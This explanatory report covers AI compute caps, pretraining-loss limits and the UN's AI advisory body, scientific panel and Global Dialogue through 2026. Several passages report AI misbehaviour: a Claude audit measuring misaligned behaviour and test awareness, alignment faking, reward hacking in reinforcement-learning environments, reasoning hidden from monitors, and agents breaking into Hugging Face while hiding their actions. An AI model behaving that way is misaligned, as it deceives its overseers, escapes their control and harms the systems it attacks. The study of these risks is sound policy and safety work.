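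So a cap of 10²⁶, which would have sounded severe in 2023, would have allowed most of the Claude models released in 2026. Governments could set a lower cap, but they would then have to police the smaller, less conspicuous runs described above. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. If modest clusters can train dangerous models, inspectors have to watch far more places. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

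Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, was less pessimistic. McCandlish had said "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more. Nesov guessed that Fable 5, one of the strongest, might have taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that methods developed since had made training about three times as efficient. Matching Fable 5 would then still take about 10²⁶ FLOP, and matching its successors would take more. These are an outsider's guesses, but the reasoning is sound, because whether a cap works depends on the compute needed for dangerous capabilities, not on the compute used to train a typical product.

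The disclosure also raises a problem for Tallinn's calculation, which attached a risk of 1 to 50% to every tenfold increase in compute. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so reaching 10²⁶ is a fivefold increase, or about 0.7 of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale. Even Nesov's guess for Fable 5 is only fifteen times GPT-4, or 1.2 steps, while Tallinn expected a pace that would have produced at least two by December 2026. McCandlish spoke only for Anthropic, and other companies may have used much more compute.

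By this count, humanity's survival since 2023 is weaker evidence against Tallinn's higher numbers than it first appears. At 50% per step, the chance of surviving 1.2 steps is about 44%, compared with 25% for two. But the count also implies that the models of 2026 are barely more dangerous than GPT-4, which Tallinn plainly does not believe. He could fix the estimate by counting "effective compute", which multiplies the operations by the gain in efficiency. A threefold gain would then add about half a step with no new chips. Effective compute would measure risk better but be harder to put into law, because officials can count operations but would have to argue with each company about how good its algorithms are.

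Kaplan also pointed out that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Companies use it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning as well as for the final training run. This suggests limiting all the compute a company uses for AI development. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a precedent from arms control. It restricted the number of centrifuges and the stock of enriched uranium, as well as the level of enrichment. Companies would find it harder to escape a limit on total compute by making training runs more efficient, but the limit would intrude much more on how they work, and better algorithms would still erode it.

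### Limiting what the model has learned

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed another measure two weeks before Anthropic's disclosure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that companies should compare models by how well they predict text. A model's loss is the average of −log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next, and its perplexity is e raised to that loss. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1, and a model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2.

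Pachocki wanted developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone. For Tallinn's purposes, limiting loss has a clear advantage over limiting FLOP, because a more efficient algorithm lowers the loss and so moves a developer closer to the limit. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins. The milestones would provide a condition for resuming development, which the pause letter lacked, although Pachocki was proposing a commitment by companies and not a legal ban.

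OpenAI started the discussion by publishing its own losses. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, found that the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, even though the models came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from training after pretraining, apart from one larger model, GPT-4.5.

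This is further evidence against Tallinn's 2023 focus on pretraining. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had already warned that lawmakers were relying on the assumption that greater capability would come from more pretraining, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

Kaplan made the same point with numbers. The table below uses 机器之心's report of OpenAI's published losses and of scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

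| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. A cap on pretraining compute could have a similar flaw, because GPT-4.5 was the larger model. Semafor paraphrased Tallinn as asking for a cap on compute used "to train new models", which can include reinforcement learning, and California's law counts it. But according to backslashN, McCandlish's figures already include reinforcement learning, so most of the 2026 Claude models would still be below 10²⁶ if every stage were counted.

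Kaplan also objected that companies could get around a limit. They could make the loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how they finish pretraining, because customers do not choose models for their low loss. They could also pretrain smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thought was more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks in which models earn rewards), and a flaw in one of them can teach a model to seek high scores by bad means.

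He supported this with an automated audit of four Claude models that had gone through later training together. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and the largest, Fable 5.2, 2.67. If that pattern holds, more capable models are easier to align, contrary to what Tallinn expected. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so the audit cannot rule out Tallinn's greatest worry about training, that a model might only be pretending to be aligned. Four models from one company are also too few to settle the matter, and Kaplan called the evidence preliminary.

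There is also evidence for limiting pretraining. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepted this but expected the monitoring models to improve too. He wanted to keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working within the companies would check unreleased models.

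Kaplan's measures seem a better basis for regulation than any single number, but Tallinn's cap was attractive because an inspector can check chips and electricity without trusting the developer. Most of Kaplan's measures require access to the model, and some can be applied only after the training run that Tallinn wanted to prevent. No one knows where to set the limits, either. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's response to OpenAI's graph, that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on it. Officials could still use a compute threshold to decide which projects to inspect, though not to determine which models are safe.

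### What he was asking for in December 2026

Tallinn returned to the subject in an interview with Laura Kuenssberg, which the BBC previewed the day after Anthropic's disclosure. He expected extinction within a few years if people did not keep AI under control, and he wanted a moratorium on training. Dina reported that models already in use could remain so. He did not think any government had realised what was about to happen.

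His demands had hardened since 2023, when he asked for a short pause and a cap on the size of training runs. He had earlier described AI that develops better AI as a future danger, but now said that AI was already helping to build more AI and that capabilities were growing exponentially as a result. International Business Times reported that he was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which models develop more advanced successors without human oversight.

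The companies had moved partway towards Tallinn's position. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and security, according to 机器之心. Amodei did not call for a general moratorium.

Tallinn also cited the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models as a step in the right direction. By his own reasoning it was a small step, because blocking a release protects the public from misuse but still lets the company use the model for research. In November, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on its capability index, compared with 179.4 for the best model it had released. If the danger is AI that builds better AI, the unreleased models matter most. A moratorium on training would address this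 danger more directly, but officials would still have to decide which training runs it covered, and they would face the same measurement problems as with a cap.

The BBC noted that some critics see stark predictions about AI as product hype, as they did in 2023. Others dismiss the industry's calls for regulation as a way for the largest developers to protect their lead. This second criticism has some merit because Tallinn would exempt existing models, so Anthropic could go on selling Claude while smaller rivals were forbidden to train anything better.

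## What was his role on the UN's advisory body on AI, and what came of its work?

On 26 October 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, appointed Tallinn to a new High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. Tallinn had spent the year asking companies and governments to stop or limit the training of large models. The body could only recommend ways for countries to govern AI together, and no government or company had to follow its advice.

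Guterres first proposed such a body in 2020, in his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. The UN's public call for experts, *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, accepted self-nominations and closed on 31 August 2023. The UN later put the number of nominations at more than 2,000.

The terms of reference, printed in the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), gave the members a year, with a possible extension. They had to give Guterres a first report by the end of 2023 and a second by 31 August 2024, which could include detailed plans for an international AI agency. They also had to "fully respect" existing UN structures and the prerogatives of states, regions and industry, which left little room for anything as intrusive as a cap on computing power.

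Guterres's priorities also differed from those of Tallinn, who had taken up the subject of AI because of doomsday scenarios. In his launch remarks (UN, 2023), Guterres worried about misinformation, discrimination, surveillance and fraud, and about poor countries missing the benefits of AI. He added that, "without entering into a host of doomsday scenarios", malicious use could threaten democracy.

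### Who else was on it

Sources differ on the number of members. The Mozilla Foundation (2023) announced a body of 32 experts, probably because the UN had earlier promised "up to 32" on its web page *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. The UN's official list, *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), has 39 names, including Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy, whose office housed the secretariat.

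All members served in a personal capacity, so Tallinn did not represent Estonia or FLI. The UN listed him as co-founder of the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. His biography in the UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* also mentions FLI, his angel investing and his former directorship at DeepMind, but not Anthropic, whose first funding round he had led. The omission is surprising, though other members also had commercial interests. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, co-chaired the body with Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft were also members.

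Some members were government officials, including the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates and Singapore's chief AI officer. Those from the United States, China and Russia were mostly academics. Anna Abramova ran the AI centre at a Moscow university, while Zeng Yi and Zhang Linghan worked at Chinese research institutions and also advised official committees. Alondra Nelson, an American professor, had been acting director of the White House science office. So Tallinn was working with people from the countries that would have to agree on any limit to AI training, but none of them could commit a government to one.

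Other members had concerns very different from Tallinn's, focusing on harm that people were already suffering. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who advised Mozilla on AI accountability, audits the datasets that developers use to train models. Nighat Dad, who runs the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan, works on privacy, free speech and online abuse of women.

The members described their final report as a "majority consensus" and did not expect anyone to endorse every point, so Tallinn's name in it is weak evidence of what he believed. It is not evidence that he had influence, because the report does not attribute recommendations to individual members or show what he argued for. His SCAI biography, from six weeks after the launch, lists several advisory posts but not the UN one.

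### Two reports, seven recommendations

The members published an interim report on 21 December 2023, eight weeks after the body's launch. The press release, *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, 2023), sets out five principles. AI governance should include everyone, serve the public interest, go together with data governance, work through a network of existing institutions, and be based on international law.

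The interim report also proposed seven functions for international institutions, which the members ranked by how "hard" they were. These ranged from scanning for new risks and building scientific consensus, the softest, to writing norms and holding countries and companies to them, the hardest. When the members invited comments, some respondents wanted a new body with "muscle and teeth", but the overall feedback was that enforcement would first need treaties and that nobody had yet made the case for it.

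The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI (2024) released its final report on 19 September 2024, with seven recommendations.

| Recommendation | Purpose |
|---|---|
| International scientific panel | Report every year on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, and publish extra reports when new risks emerge |
| Policy dialogue | Bring governments and others together twice a year to compare rules and share information about serious incidents |
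| AI standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and standards for testing AI, and find the gaps |
| Capacity development network | Link training centres that offer expertise, compute and data to officials and researchers |
| Global fund for AI | Pay for compute, data and testing tools in countries that cannot afford them |
| Global AI data framework | Agree common principles for the data that developers use to train models |
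| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support the other six and advise the Secretary-General |

None of these would restrict the training of frontier models. The members discussed compute mainly as something that poor countries lack. They noted that none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters able to train large models was in a developing country, though they admitted this was a rough indicator because most such clusters are poorly suited to advanced AI. They wanted the fund to "put a floor under the AI divide".

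Tallinn was asking for a cap on the most advanced AI models. This was compatible with what the members wanted, since they had in mind small and medium-sized models, such as one that could train farmers in their own language, which would fall far below any such cap. But the members were trying to spread AI development more widely, while Tallinn was trying to stop the most advanced part of it.

### Loss of control and the agency they did not recommend

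The members wrote that some people had raised fears of extinction in their consultations, and a footnote in the executive summary links to the extinction statement Tallinn had signed. They said they did not know whether a utopian or dystopian future was more likely, and chose to focus on near-term opportunities and risks.

A survey helps to explain that choice. In May 2024 Gill's office asked 348 experts from 68 countries how worried they were that various harms would get substantially worse over the next 18 months. Of these experts, 78% were worried about damage to the information people rely on. Fewer than half were worried about unintended autonomous actions by AI, the category that included loss of human control. Experts from outside the UN's Western group were more worried about this category (3.28 out of 5 on average) than those inside it (2.95), which counts against the view that loss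 of control is a preoccupation of rich countries.

However, the survey covered only 18 months, a short horizon for assessing Tallinn's concern. That period ended in November 2025, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following summer.

The members were firmest about limits on weapons. They opposed letting AI make decisions to kill and urged governments to finish negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. For AI research, they suggested only that "red lines" might one day be necessary. One precedent they cited is closer to Tallinn's position than any of their recommendations. Limits on gene-splicing in the 1970s tied the required level of containment to the estimated risk, and essentially prohibited some high-risk experiments that nobody could guarantee to contain. A similar rule for AI would forbid a training run if the developer could not guarantee to contain the result,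 and Tallinn believed that no developer could guarantee this.

The members also considered an international agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, but did not recommend one. Governments had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation. The members doubted the comparison with nuclear weapons that Tallinn relied on for his proposed compute agreements. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and the members expected that turning AI into a weapon would be inexpensive and easy to hide. That is a good objection to treating the two kinds of weapon alike, but Tallinn wanted to control the training of frontier models, not their use.

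They did describe what might change their minds:

- the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain
- systems that investigators could not trace to any person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence", which they did not see in the AI of 2024

The members recognised that governments might respond too late if they waited for a threat to emerge. They proposed that experts keep watch, while Tallinn wanted to stop training first and make developers prove that it was safe to continue. His approach is safer if control can fail suddenly, but it gives up the benefits of new models until someone can provide that proof.

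### The scientific panel

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, three days after the final report came out. The OECD (2025) says the recommendations provided "inspiration" for the compact. In 2025, the General Assembly acted on the first two recommendations by setting up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

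IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* traces the panel directly to the Advisory Body's proposal. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026, according to UNRIC's *Anna Korhonen appointed for UN panel on Artificial Intelligence*. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist.

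The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report covers seven subjects, from AI science and the economy to human rights and child safety. Bengio said that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". The panel also noted that governments need evidence before they act, but clear evidence may arrive too late.

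The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face incident, on 21 September. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allowed it to do so. All three conditions had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel first blamed poor cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

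This is close to what Tallinn had warned of in 2023, and it comes from a panel with experts from every region. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI would stay controllable. By the Advisory Body's own conditions, the case for considering an agency is stronger than it was in 2024, because a documented incident now supports the prospect of uncontrollable systems. The panel reviewed milder practices, such as incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, and one member, Qinghua Lu, warned that these might not be enough for more capable agents.

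Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that the panel's definition of AI doesn't mention the people who develop and train the models. He pointed out that the preliminary report itself attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. His objection should matter to anyone who wants to limit training, since a limit has to apply to somebody. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that account for political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to be believed.

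### The Global Dialogue, and whether the UN is too slow

About 1,500 delegates attended the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to 每日经济新闻's *首届全球人工智能治理对话在日内瓦举行* (2026). The organisers chose four priorities: the opportunities and effects of AI, gaps in countries' capacity, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that participants wanted to move from abstract ethics to concrete implementation, but it reported no binding commitment. Guterres said that any future agreement must put safety first, especially children's safety.

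The process has been slow compared with the pace of AI development. The panel's first report appeared 21 months after the Advisory Body recommended a panel, and about six years after Guterres's roadmap. The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) gives the panel's estimate that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would have grown between eightfold and fortyfold over those 21 months. The Advisory Body also wanted a dialogue twice a year, but the second meeting will be in New York in May 2027, ten months after the first, according to *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026). Once the panel was set up, it moved much faster, assessing the Hugging Face incident within the same season.

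Defenders of the UN usually argue that it includes countries that other forums leave out. The Advisory Body looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, including 48 of Africa's 54, had joined none. It also found that only seven countries had joined all of them, but that figure is less informative because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement, which countries outside the G7 could not have joined. Most of the other initiatives were declarations or sets of principles, so the UN is not unusual in producing non-binding texts.

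Inclusion also has practical value. Song Haitao, a panel member who directs an AI institute in Shanghai, told the Dialogue that developing countries generally lack the capacity to evaluate AI, audit its safety and set standards. A shared panel gives them an assessment that does not come from an AI company or its home country.

Wide membership matters less at the start for the limits Tallinn wanted than agreement between the United States and China, where the leading developers are. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) found the two countries moving further apart in the same summer as the Geneva meeting. If they agreed on a limit, other countries' participation would become important, because a developer could otherwise move its training to a country that had not signed.
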